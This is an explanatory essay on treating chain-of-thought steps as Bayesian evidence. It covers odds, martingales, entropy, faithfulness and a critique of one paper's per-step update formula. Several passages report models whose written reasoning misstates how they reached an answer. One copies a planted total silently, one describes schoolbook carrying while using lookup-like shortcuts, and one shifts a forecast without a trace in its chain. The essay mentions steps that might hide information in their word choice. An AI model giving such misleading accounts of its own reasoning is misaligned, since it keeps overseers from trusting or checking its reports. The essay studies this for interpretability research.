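# Chain-of-thought as Bayesian updating: when reasoning steps act as evidence, and when they are not the basis of the answer

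## What a chain of thought is and what Bayesian updating requires

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a large language model writes between a question and its final answer. A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict how a given text will continue, and it often answers hard questions better if it writes out some steps first. One account of this improvement treats each step as evidence. The model starts with a probability for each possible answer, and each step changes those probabilities, much as a test result changes a doctor's opinion about a patient. Researchers can then compare the model's behaviour with Bayes' rule, the theorem that specifies how probabilities should change in response to evidence. Whether this comparison is appropriate depends on what the probabilities refer to and on whether the written steps contribute to the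 answer.

Many papers already assume that a chain of thought is a true account of the model's computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, the method or the safety argument depended on this assumption. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

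### How a model writes a chain

Barez and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model typically writes that the perimeter is the sum of the sides, that the third side is the square root of 25 + 144, which is 13 cm, and that the total is therefore 30 cm.

The model produces this text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The model produces the final "30 cm" the same way. When the choice is random, the same question can lead to different chains on different runs, and sometimes to different answers.

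Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a typical experimental setup in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions from eight test sets and sampled 100 chains for each question. They counted each sentence as a step, and the chains averaged four steps. After each chain, they asked for the single most likely answer and recorded the probability the model assigned to each option.

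The model writes the chain before the answer and has it in context when it computes the answer. Lanham and colleagues point out that this does not prove the chain causes the answer. The question is also in context, so the model could work out "30 cm" directly from the question and write the Pythagorean steps only because text of this kind usually contains them. To test whether the steps affect the answer, researchers have to alter them and see whether the answer changes.

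### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) has a racehorse at 7 to 5, which means a 7 in 12 chance of winning. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are its odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

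Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives the example of a medical test. One person in a hundred has a condition. The test comes back positive for 95% of those who have it and for 5% of those who don't, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 95/5 = 19. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 19 gives posterior odds of 19 to 99, a probability of about 16%. Ignoring the prior and treating 19 to 1 as the posterior odds gives 95% instead, a mistake known as base-rate neglect.

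In a chain of thought, the hypothesis could be "the answer is 30 cm" and the evidence could be a reasoning step. A step with a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds, even if it sounds sensible. "The perimeter is the sum of all sides" is probably such a step, because a model would be about as likely to write it before answering 32 cm as before answering 30 cm.

The likelihoods are hard to obtain. Doctors know a test's error rates because someone tried it on people whose condition was already known. Nobody has a table of how often a given sentence appears in chains of thought when one answer is right and how often when another is, so any formula that treats steps as evidence needs another source for those numbers.

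### When evidence adds up

Suppose the patient takes a second test and it is also positive. If the two tests err independently, the second result multiplies the odds by 19 again, giving 361 to 99, or a probability of 78%. This second multiplication assumes conditional independence, which means that once the patient's true condition is given, the first result carries no further information about the second. Among the ill, for example, the second test is positive 95% of the time whatever the first one showed.

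This is weaker than plain independence, which fails here. A randomly chosen person has a 5.9% chance of testing positive, while someone who has just tested positive has a 19.5% chance of testing positive again, only because the first result makes it more likely that they have the condition.

Now suppose that the laboratory only photocopied the first report. The second "result" was bound to agree with the first, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 16%. Steps in a chain are often closer to the photocopy than to a fresh test, because the model generates each step from the text that includes all the earlier ones. A correct calculation therefore uses the probability of each step under each answer, *given the question and the earlier steps*. Multiplying ratios calculated for each step separately would count the same consideration several times.

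### The expected posterior equals the prior

Bayes' rule has a consequence that researchers can test without knowing any likelihoods. Before the patient takes the test, the doctor can list what might happen. With a probability of 5.9% the result is positive and the belief goes to 16.1%. With a probability of 94.1% it is negative and the belief drops to about 0.05%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average to

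0.059 × 0.161 + 0.941 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.01,

which is the prior. This holds for any evidence whatever, and Liang proves it in one line from the law of iterated expectations. Probability theorists call a quantity with this property a martingale. The intuition is that a reasoner who expects to be more confident tomorrow should be more confident already.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applies the martingale property to language models. If *b* is the belief at the start of the reasoning and Δ*b* is the change by the end, then for a Bayesian the average of Δ*b* is zero at every value of *b*. A model violates this property if it tends to move further towards the answer it initially favoured.

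In any test of this kind, the average has to use the reasoner's own probabilities. An observer who already knows that the patient is ill expects the doctor's belief to rise from 1% to about 15%, even if the doctor is updating correctly. Similarly, if a model's confidence in the right answer rises on questions chosen because the right answer is known, that rise alone doesn't show that the model is updating incorrectly.

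Passing this check proves little. Liang also shows that any spread of posteriors that averages to the prior could have come from some source of evidence. A doctor who never looked at the test result and drew lots to choose between 16.1% and 0.05%, in the right proportions, would pass the check.

### Entropy and mutual information

Several studies describe a chain's progress by how much uncertainty is left, usually measured as entropy. For a set of possibilities with probabilities *p*, entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p*, in bits. It is zero when one possibility is certain and largest when all are equally likely. *Information Theory* (Ghahramani, 2000) gives the example of a dinner guest who has lost the number of a friend's apartment, in a building with four floors of eight apartments each. The 32 equally likely apartments give an entropy of log₂ 32 = 5 bits. A neighbour mentions that the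 friend lives on the top floor, which leaves eight possibilities and 3 bits, so the remark conveyed 2 bits of information.

Mutual information is the average of such reductions over everything the neighbour might have replied:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X) is the entropy of the apartment and H(X | Y) is the average entropy left once the floor is known. Knowing the floor leaves eight possible apartments, so the mutual information is 5 − 3 = 2 bits. If X and Y are independent, the mutual information is zero.

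Mutual information measures the average reduction in entropy, so a single good piece of evidence can still increase uncertainty. In the medical example, the doctor starts out nearly sure that the patient is healthy, with an entropy of 0.08 bits, and a positive result raises it to 0.64 bits. Averaged over both results, the entropy falls to 0.044 bits, so the mutual information is positive (about 0.037 bits). Likewise, a reasoning step that casts doubt on a confident first guess may be the most valuable one in the chain.

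Ghahramani also notes that entropy is always relative to somebody's probabilities. For example, a meteorologist is less uncertain about tomorrow's weather than most people. An entropy figure for a chain of thought therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the distribution and the outcomes it covers.

### The model's answer and the correct answer

The two obvious candidates are the answer the model will give, A, which varies with the chain it samples, and the correct answer, Y, which stays the same whatever the model writes.

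Lanham and colleagues have an example in which the two come apart. The question says that 30% of all "Huhulians" own at least one TV and that 24% of those own at least four, and asks what percentage own at least four. The correct option is D, 7.2%, and in an undisturbed chain the model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chose it. The researchers then planted a mistake in the chain, changing 24% to 20%, and let the model carry on from there. It worked out 6%, found no such option, declared that the answer was C, 4.67%, and gave C as its final answer. (7.2% is actually nearer to 6%.)

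By the end of that chain, the entropy of A was near zero, but the answer was wrong. A reader interested in Y should have drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same text. A calculation that gives a number missing from the options is a sign of an error and therefore a reason to trust C less, even though the text makes C the near-certain output.

The martingale property also means different things for the two targets. It tests reasoning for beliefs about Y, but beliefs about A satisfy it however well or badly the model reasons. To see why, let the belief about A be the share of each answer over all the ways the model might continue. Averaging that share over the possible next steps, weighted by how often the model writes each one, always gives the current share.

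### Five measures of belief

Neither probability is on display while a model is writing. Studies use five substitutes for a "belief" partway through a chain.

- The rollout distribution is the share of each final answer when the researchers let the model continue many times from the same partial chain.
- A forced answer is what the model gives when they cut the chain short and make it answer at once, which *Conformal Thinking* (2026) does by adding the marker that ends the model's thinking and then a phrase that calls for an answer.
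- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some fact, such as the coming answer, from the model's internal activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes the text.
- The stated probability is the figure the model writes when someone asks how confident it is.
- A judge's reading is a score that a second model assigns to the text, as when He and colleagues have GPT-4o rate the belief expressed in a reasoning step between 0 and 1 (they say openly that they use the word "belief" loosely).

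Rollouts and forced answers both give information about A, but they can differ. Halfway through the triangle problem, before the 13 has appeared, nearly every rollout may end at 30 cm while a forced answer is a guess. Stated probabilities and judges' scores are, at least nominally, about Y. A probe estimates whatever its training labels recorded. The probe in *Conformal Thinking* was trained on competition mathematics to predict whether the model's candidate answers were correct. The probes in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) were trained to predict whether ten sampled answers would agree with one another.

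Ghosh and colleagues compared three of the measures on five small Qwen2.5 models, using factual and mathematical questions. Agreement among sampled answers matched the probes' output moderately well in most cases. Stated confidence was almost unrelated to either, with a pooled correlation of 0.086. It was also inconsistent across formats. When the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five verbal labels, and for a choice between answering and passing, no two formats correlated above 0.25. The models gave a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 numerical replies, but passed on about a quarter of those questions when a wrong answer carried a penalty.

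The same text can also have different effects on the likelihood a model assigns to an answer and on the confidence it states. In a conversational experiment with one 7-billion-parameter model, *Not One Belief* (2026) found that the answer's likelihood rose but stated confidence did not in 172 of 200 cases, and in 51 of those, stated confidence fell. The drop did not appear in other model families, so it may be specific to that one.

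Model size probably explains part of the disorder. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's underlying belief from many different responses, then measures how much of that belief's predictive power a single stated probability recovers. The figure is over 90% for the best models and much lower for weak ones.

Even in larger models, though, a stated probability may measure the wrong thing. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and rated their confidence, and only then could choose to keep the answer or withdraw it. Confidence ratings on a scale of verbal labels separated kept answers from withdrawn ones better than they separated right answers from wrong ones. This held in all eight combinations of model and question set, and the two scores differed by 0.05 to 0.26 on a scale where 0.5 is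 chance and 1 is perfect. The probability the model gave to the answer token showed no consistent gap. So a number that reads like a probability for Y seems to partly reflect how firmly the model will hold to A.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a model's answers to forecasting questions with and without a chain of thought. When the model was forced to answer without reasoning, its answer matched the one it most often gave after full reasoning on 67% of the test questions, so the reasoning changed the answer on a third of them. Its stated confidence was nearly the same with and without the chain (a correlation of 0.90), and by that measure the reasoning hardly moved the model's belief. The study also found 119 cases in which the forecast shifted with no sign of the change in the chain, although a probe detected it.

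### Faithfulness and post-hoc reasoning

A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that its steps reflect the computation that produced the answer. According to Barez and colleagues, a faithful explanation identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined. It need not include every operation inside the network, just as a person can explain a chess move well without describing neurons.

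Post-hoc reasoning is reasoning produced after the answer is effectively settled. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) defines it by function, as steps that rationalise a predetermined answer. Lanham and colleagues define it by timing, as reasoning that follows once the conclusion is already guaranteed, and do not equate it with unfaithfulness. Steps written after the answer is settled could still happen to describe how the model reached it, and steps that do change the answer might work through something other than their plain meaning, such as information hidden in the choice of words.

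A chain of thought can be logically valid and still misreport where the answer came from. Barez and colleagues imagine adding a false line to the triangle question, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may copy the 32 into its last step and never mention its source. If the planted total were the correct 30, the model could copy it and still write out the whole Pythagorean derivation. Every line would be valid and the answer right, so the chain would show no sign of the copying. They also cite a real case, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it had got the result, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which is sound but leaves out part of what the network did.

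For the same reason, checking a chain against a correct worked solution cannot show that the chain is faithful. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes this point about small synthetic problems, where the correct intermediate step is known. A chain that matches that step may be real stepwise reasoning or an explanation after the fact, and the text would be the same either way.

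*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes faithful from unfaithful chains by the routes information takes from the question to the answer. In a faithful chain, information passes from the question to the steps and from the steps to the answer. In an unfaithful chain, information also passes directly from the question to the answer. If all of it passed through the steps, the answer would be conditionally independent of the question given the chain. At the other extreme, the question alone determines the answer, so the answer's entropy is zero before the first step and no step can lower it. Across many questions, the steps in such a chain may still predict the answer perfectly, because the same shortcut shapes both. High mutual information between steps and answers therefore doesn't show that the steps affect the answer. To test whether they do, an experimenter has to replace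 a step with one that the question does not support and see whether the answer follows the step or the question.

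## The formula that treats each step as evidence

The idea that each step revises a probability by Bayes' rule appears as an explicit equation in a paper about medical imaging. Mohsin and Abdulrashid (2025), in *Few-Shot Multimodal Medical Imaging*, ask how well a classifier can diagnose a disease when it has only a handful of labelled scans to learn from, together with patients' records. Towards the end of their theory they turn to chain of thought, interpret it as a series of Bayesian updates, and print this:

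p(y | sᵢ, x, t) = [ p(sᵢ | y, x, t) / p(sᵢ | x, t) ] × p(y | sᵢ₋₁, x, t)

The scan is *x*, and *t* is the accompanying structured clinical information, such as a health record. The outcome is *y*, for example whether a lesion is malignant, and *sᵢ* is the *i*-th reasoning step. The last term is the belief before the step, and the left side is the belief after it. The fraction is the factor by which the step changes the belief. It is the probability of the step if the outcome is *y*, divided by the step's probability averaged over all outcomes. Since *y* is the patient's actual condition, the target is the correct answer rather than a model's answer.

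For the first step, with nothing before it, the formula is Bayes' rule. The formula becomes a problem at the second step, because none of its four terms contains the whole history of the chain.

### The exact rule

Suppose that a lesion is equally likely to be malignant or benign. The first reasoning step is that its border is irregular, and the second is that it has grown since last year. Each step has a probability of 0.8 if the lesion is malignant and 0.2 if it is benign, which is a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose also that, once the diagnosis is fixed, neither step makes the other more likely. (These numbers are for a reader who has not yet worked out everything the scan and the record imply, since steps that a model derives from those alone bring no new data.)

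Write *h* for the history, meaning all the steps before the *i*-th. There are two ways to split up the probability that the outcome is *y* and the next step is *sᵢ*:

p(y, sᵢ | h, x, t) = p(sᵢ | y, h, x, t) × p(y | h, x, t)

p(y, sᵢ | h, x, t) = p(y | sᵢ, h, x, t) × p(sᵢ | h, x, t)

Setting the right-hand sides equal and dividing gives the exact rule:

p(y | sᵢ, h, x, t) = [ p(sᵢ | y, h, x, t) / p(sᵢ | h, x, t) ] × p(y | h, x, t)

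This formula is an identity, so it holds for any joint distribution of outcomes and steps, provided the step has nonzero probability. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) gives the same rule for a general sequence of observations and then expands it into a product. The posterior after *n* steps is the prior, times the probability of the first step given *y*, times the probability of the second given *y* and the first, and so on, divided by the probability of the whole sequence. On a logarithmic scale, the contributions add.

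So a product of per-step factors always exists, even if the steps are not independent. Assuming independence is convenient because it lets someone work out each factor without looking at the earlier steps.

In the example, the first step raises the belief in malignancy from 0.5 to 0.8. For the second step, the numerator is 0.8. The denominator is the probability of reading that the lesion has grown, given that its border is irregular, which is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The new belief is 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.68 = 0.941. The odds form gives the same result, with odds of 1 × 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or a probability of 16/17.

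### What the printed equation needs

Taken literally, the left side of the printed equation is the belief given only the latest step of the chain. Bayes' rule for that belief uses the original prior, p(y | x, t). The printed equation uses p(y | sᵢ₋₁, x, t) instead, so it is correct only if the two are equal, meaning the previous step gave no information about *y*. For the equation to hold throughout a chain of ten steps, each of the first nine would have to be uninformative on its own. In the example, the belief given only the growth of the lesion is 0.8, but the right side comes to 0.8 / 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.28.

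The *sᵢ* on the left is presumably shorthand for everything up to step *i*, and the *sᵢ₋₁* on the right for everything up to the step before. Reading them this way corrects two of the four terms, but not the two in the fraction. The fraction's numerator, p(sᵢ | y, x, t), matches the exact one if the steps are independent given *y*. People commonly make this simplifying assumption, often knowingly. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which weighs indicators of consciousness, calls its own version of the assumption unrealistic. It keeps the assumption partly because likelihoods for correlated indicators are much harder to specify and the extra parameters would risk overfitting.

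The denominator is still wrong, though. The printed formula uses the probability of the second step before the first has been read, which is 0.5, but it should use the probability after the first has been read, which is 0.68. Dividing by 0.5 again gives malignancy a probability of 1.28, and gives a benign lesion 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.08. These add up to 0.68 / 0.5 = 1.36 instead of 1.

This error is easy to fix. The denominator is the same for every outcome, so a wrong one only changes the scale. Dividing 1.28 by 1.36 gives the correct 0.941. Working in odds avoids the problem because the denominator cancels.

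The printed denominator would be correct if the steps were independent when the outcome is unknown, as well as when it is known. But with two possible outcomes, at most one step in the whole chain could then be informative. Any two steps that each shift the belief in *y* are correlated when the outcome is unknown, just as one positive test makes a second more likely.

With more outcomes, the charitable reading of the equation can work. Suppose the dinner guest is looking for one apartment among 32, and one neighbour names the floor while another says which of its eight doors is the right one. Neither remark helps to predict the other, yet the first raises the probability of the right apartment from 1/32 to 1/8 and the second raises it to 1. The charitable reading gives both updates exactly. It suits steps that settle separate parts of an answer, but two findings about the same lesion don't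 do that.

### A step that restates an earlier one

Suppose the second step is instead "the edges of the lesion are uneven", which only restates the first. This step was certain to appear whichever diagnosis is right, so the numerator and denominator of the exact rule are both 1 and the belief stays at 0.8.

The printed equation again gives 1.28, or 0.941 after rescaling. It can't distinguish the two cases because the restatement, considered by itself, also has a probability of 0.8 for malignant lesions and 0.2 for benign ones. The cases differ only in how the second step relates to the first, and the equation has no term for that. Ten restatements of the irregular border would produce odds of more than four million to one that the lesion is malignant.

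In an intermediate case, the second step is a restatement half the time and a fresh observation the other half, and the reader can't tell which. The second step then agrees with the first with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the lesion is malignant, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is benign. The second step's likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.5.

| Second step | Its likelihood ratio, given the first | Correct belief | Printed equation | Printed equation, rescaled |
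|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a fresh observation | 4 | 0.941 | 1.28 | 0.941 |
| A restatement half the time | 1.5 | 0.857 | 1.28 | 0.941 |
| Always a restatement | 1 | 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.941 |

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated such intermediate values for three reports from one source, each right 65% of the time, at different correlations between their errors. When all three agree, they are worth 3 independent reports at a correlation of zero, 1.702 at 0.3, 1.274 at 0.6 and 1 at a correlation of one. Starting from even odds, they raise belief to 86%, 74%, 69% and 65% respectively. Even a modest correlation removes much of the value of the second and third reports.

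They then gave the reports to language models, along with the exact process that had generated them. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost perfectly. Claude Haiku 5.5 over-counted them at every level of correlation, and gave three perfectly correlated reports a weight of 2.9, nearly as much as three independent ones deserve. GPT-6 Luna mostly stayed too close to the prior. The two accurate models had some reasoning switched on and the other two had it off, but they also differ in other ways, so the cause isn't clear. An instruction to count each source only once made the two accurate models worse when the reports were independent, so it wasn't a safe remedy. The prompts in all these tests specified how strongly the reports depended on one another, but nobody knows this for the steps of a chain of thought.

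Restatement is common in real chains. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) turned chains from three open-weight models into graphs, with steps as nodes and arrows for dependencies on earlier steps. A separate language model labelled the dependencies and found that 10.8% of the steps belonged to groups with the same or closely rephrased content. The researchers merged these groups to keep repetition from inflating the graphs. This figure excludes steps that depend on earlier ones in other ways, such as by following from them.

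Separate chains are more plausibly independent than steps within one chain. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) treats separate samples from a fixed prompt as independent, but notes that this fails once the samples branch from a common beginning. The same problem arises within a chain, because every step after the first shares its beginning with the steps before it.

One way to avoid the problem is not to multiply. *Think or Not?* (2025) measures a chain's progress by forcing the model to answer after each step and recording its probability for each candidate answer. The context includes the question and all the steps so far, so no formula can count the same finding twice. The model's probabilities may still double-count a finding, and they are for the model's own answer rather than for *y*.

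### More than two answers

The odds form is easy to misapply when a question has more than two possible answers, because "wrong" then covers several possibilities.

Suppose there are three equally likely diagnoses, A, B and C, and two steps that each have a probability of 0.8 under A, 0.2 under B and 0.5 under C. The steps are independent given any one diagnosis. The correct belief in A after both steps is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04 + 0.25) = 0.69. If B and C are grouped as "not A", each step has an average probability of 0.35 under "not A", which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. Multiplying the prior odds of A by this ratio twice gives a belief of 0.72. This is wrong because the steps are not independent given "not A". The first step makes C more likely relative to B, which makes the second step more likely.

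AI researchers argued about this in the 1980s, over an expert system for mineral exploration called PROSPECTOR. *Independence Assumptions and Bayesian Updating* (Glymour, 1985) describes the program as assuming that pieces of evidence were independent given each hypothesis and also given its negation. Three other researchers had claimed to prove that, with more than two hypotheses, these assumptions prevent any evidence from changing any probability. Glymour found a counterexample with three equally likely hypotheses and two pieces of evidence. The first piece is irrelevant to the hypotheses, like a coin toss. The second occurs exactly when the first hypothesis is true, so it settles whether that hypothesis is true, even though all the independence conditions hold. The example also refutes an older theorem that the proof relied on, which said that pieces of evidence can't change any probabilities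 if they are independent of each other, both unconditionally and given each hypothesis.

But the original critics were nearly right. Johnson's *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* (1985) showed that under PROSPECTOR's assumptions, at most one piece of evidence can alter the probability of any given hypothesis. So for a chain of thought about a question with four options, we can't consistently assume that the steps are independent both when an option is right and when it is wrong, and also let several steps change that option's probability. Using a separate likelihood for each option, as in the calculation that gave 0.69, avoids this problem.

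### What the claim about contraction promises

Mohsin and Abdulrashid follow their equation with a claim they call "stepwise posterior contraction". It says that if each step provides conditionally independent evidence about *y* given the earlier steps, then

E[KL(Qᵢ ‖ P)] = E[KL(Qᵢ₋₁ ‖ P)] + I(θ; sᵢ | x, t, h)

*P* is the prior and *Qᵢ* is the posterior after step *i*, both distributions over θ, the parameters of the diagnostic model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, E is the average over the steps that might have occurred, and I is mutual information. On average, each step moves the posterior further from the prior by the amount of information it adds to what the earlier steps provided.

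The equation is correct because it is the chain rule of mutual information, by which the information in two steps together equals the information in the first plus whatever the second adds. The rule holds for any joint distribution, so the condition about independent evidence is unnecessary.

The lesion example shows this if the claim is about *y* instead of θ. The first step provides 0.28 bits about the diagnosis, and an independent second step adds 0.18 bits on average. A second step that restates the first adds nothing and leaves the posterior unchanged. The identity holds in both cases, even though the restatement depends completely on the first step. But the *Qᵢ* must be correct posteriors. The claim would be false for rescaled beliefs from the printed equation, which would move from 0.8 to 0.941 after a restatement that contained no information.

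Mohsin and Abdulrashid recognise that a posterior can move further from the prior without becoming less uncertain. They take the contraction to be a fall in the posterior's entropy or in its distance from the truth. But each step lowers the entropy only on average, and a single step can raise it, as the positive test result did for the doctor. If the second step is that the lesion has *not* grown, the probability of malignancy falls from 0.8 back to 0.5 and the entropy rises from 0.72 bits to 1 bit. This happens 32% of the time after a first step in favour of malignancy. The distance from the truth also shrinks only on average, and only if the reasoner has the right likelihoods.

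The average does not have to keep falling either, because an information gain can be zero. A chain that only restated its first finding would leave the belief at 0.8, however long it ran. In statistics, posterior contraction usually means that the posterior closes in on the true value as data accumulate, and the claim does not guarantee that.

The equation and the claim also don't match, because the equation is about *y* and the claim is about θ. The diagnosis of one patient and the parameters of the model that makes the diagnosis are different unknowns, and evidence about one may not be evidence about the other. Suppose that θ consists of the 0.8 and the 0.2 in the example, and that the reader knows both numbers exactly. The two steps then provide no information about θ, so the claim implies no change in belief, but the belief about the diagnosis goes from 0.5 to 0.941. Information about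 θ comes instead from a set of labelled scans. A model that has finished training doesn't change its parameters while it writes a chain.

Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, state a version of the claim with the right target. Let *X*ⱼ be the state of the reasoning after step *j*, including everything from the earlier steps, and let *Y* be the correct answer. Then

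E[log p(Y | Xⱼ)] − E[log p(Y | Xⱼ₋₁)] = I(Y; Xⱼ | Xⱼ₋₁) ≥ 0

A reader who knows the correct probabilities will, on average, predict the answer at least as well after reading another step. Ton and colleagues estimate the improvement from each step by training a second language model to predict the correct answer from a partial chain and measuring how much its prediction error falls when the step is added. They also compute the change for single chains, where the error can rise, and they expect a wrong step to raise it or leave it unchanged.

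From their claim, Mohsin and Abdulrashid conclude that uncertainty and "explanation variance" both contract as the steps go by. Explanation variance is their measure of how unstable a model's explanations are, such as which part of a scan it marks as important. Their own theorem about it gives the bound

Var(explanation) ≤ C × VC(F) / n

where *C* is a constant, VC(F) measures how flexible the class of models is and *n* is the number of labelled training samples. The number of reasoning steps doesn't appear in it. More labelled scans would make the explanations more stable according to this theorem, but a longer chain would not.

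### The experiment

The paper's only experiment used a classifier rather than a language model, and it contained no reasoning steps. The researchers made synthetic 32 × 32 greyscale images, with a bright spot representing the lesion in the positive class, and gave each image a numerical age, biomarker and symptom score. A small network processed the image, another processed the numbers, and the classifier added their outputs. The researchers varied the number of labelled examples per class, using 5, 10, 20 or 40.

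The results give some support for combining two kinds of data when labels are scarce, which is the paper's main subject. With five examples per class, the combined model was right 85.6% of the time, against 69.4% for the model using images alone and 45.6% for the one using only the three numbers. By 40 examples per class, the model using images alone did better than the combined model, at 92.2% against 89.4%.

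The researchers also report that predictive uncertainty decreased as the number of examples grew, which they present as contraction of the posterior. They measured uncertainty by running the network 50 times on each test case with some units randomly switched off, and taking the variance of the outputs. But the values they list, from fewest to most examples, are 0.0002, 0.0004, 0.0005 and 0.0004, so uncertainty was lowest with the fewest examples and twice as high with the most. Even a steady fall would have been evidence about training on more data, not about reading more steps.

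### When per-step factors can be multiplied

A product of per-step factors gives the correct posterior under the following conditions.

- All the factors are about the same unknown. It has a fixed list of possible answers, exactly one of which is right, and the product starts from their prior probabilities given the question.
- Each factor is the probability of the step given the answer, the question and all the earlier steps. With factors of this kind, there is nothing further to assume about how the steps depend on one another.
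- Factors that leave out the earlier steps require the steps to be independent given each answer. Strictly, it is enough if the probability of the whole chain, divided by the product of the separate step probabilities, comes out the same for every answer. A habit of phrasing that links two steps equally under all answers therefore does no harm, but a restated finding does.
- The denominator is the probability of the step given the question and the earlier steps. Rescaling the results so that they add up to one has the same effect, and so does working with the odds between two particular answers. A denominator without the earlier steps is correct only if the steps are also independent when the answer is unknown.
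- If there are more than two answers, each one has its own likelihood. A single likelihood for "any other answer" generally breaks the independence that the multiplication relies on.
- The likelihoods are accurate for the process that wrote the chain, including its tendency to repeat itself.

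## How steps can help without bringing new data

When a language model writes a chain of thought from the question alone, every step has a likelihood ratio of 1, which is the strongest objection to calling such steps evidence.

Xu and Yu (2026), in *Probe Before You Preach*, make the argument with an example from school algebra. A student answers −4 when asked for (−2)². The student may have squared the 2 and then put the minus sign back, or mistaken the exponent for a factor and multiplied −2 by 2. Both mistakes give −4. A language model can write a long and convincing case for the first explanation, but it has seen only the exercise and the answer, which are the same either way. It would have been just as likely to write that case if the student had made the other mistake.

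### The data processing inequality

Let *X* be everything the model receives, *Z* the chain it writes and *Y* the correct answer. The chain depends only on *X* and on random numbers that have nothing to do with *Y*. Given *X*, the probability of a particular chain is therefore the same whatever *Y* is:

p(z | x, y) = p(z | x)

This makes the fraction in the exact form of Bayes' rule equal to 1 at every step, so the posterior equals the prior. The conditional mutual information I(Y; Z | X) is therefore 0.

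The data processing inequality follows quickly. By the chain rule of mutual information, there are two ways to split the information that *X* and *Z* together give about *Y*:

I(Y; X, Z) = I(Y; X) + I(Y; Z | X)

I(Y; X, Z) = I(Y; Z) + I(Y; X | Z)

The last term of the first line is zero. The last term of the second line is zero or more, because mutual information is never negative. Hence

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

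Processing data can lose information about a variable *Y* but can't add any. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) proves this result, which is called the data processing inequality. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model's final answer, which can't carry more information about the correct answer than the model's input does.

The result also sharpens an inequality from Ton and colleagues, which implies that a reader with the correct probabilities predicts *Y* at least as well, on average, after each step as before it. The average improvement is exactly zero if the reader has the question and the model wrote the chain from the question alone.

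The proof treats the model's weights (the numbers set by training) as known. A person reading the chain doesn't know what the weights contain, so the chain can inform that person as testimony does. The proof also assumes a reader who has already drawn every conclusion that follows from the question, which no actual person or model has done. In the triangle problem, the two legs determine the perimeter, so such a reader would know that the answer is 30 cm before the first step.

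### Information that a limited reasoner can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a reader with limited computing power. Their example is a set of encrypted messages from an opponent. Anyone with the public key and unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, so the encrypted messages have as much mutual information with the opponent's plans as the plain text does. But a person, or any practical program for processing language, can predict almost nothing about the plans from the encrypted messages. Decrypting the messages lets such a reader learn about the plans, even though it adds no mutual information.

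To define usable information, they start with a class V of predictors that the reasoner is able to use. Each predictor *f* takes an input *x* and assigns a probability to every possible *y*. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in the class can achieve (or come arbitrarily close to):

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[ −log f[x](y) ]

The usable information is the reduction in this penalty compared with the best prediction made without the input:

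I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If the class contains every possible predictor, these quantities equal ordinary conditional entropy and mutual information. With a smaller class, computation can create usable information, so the data processing inequality no longer holds. The definition also requires that the reasoner be able to ignore the input, so usable information is never negative.

For example, suppose the input is a list of eight fair coin tosses, the question is whether the number of heads is even, and the reasoner can combine only two items at a time. Without notes, it can use only two tosses, which leave the answer at 50%, a full bit of uncertainty. With notes, it can write down whether the first two tosses contain an even number of heads, then combine that note with the third toss, and so on. Each step still combines only two items, and the seventh note is the answer. The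 notes add one bit of usable information, although they contain no ordinary information about the answer beyond what is in the tosses.

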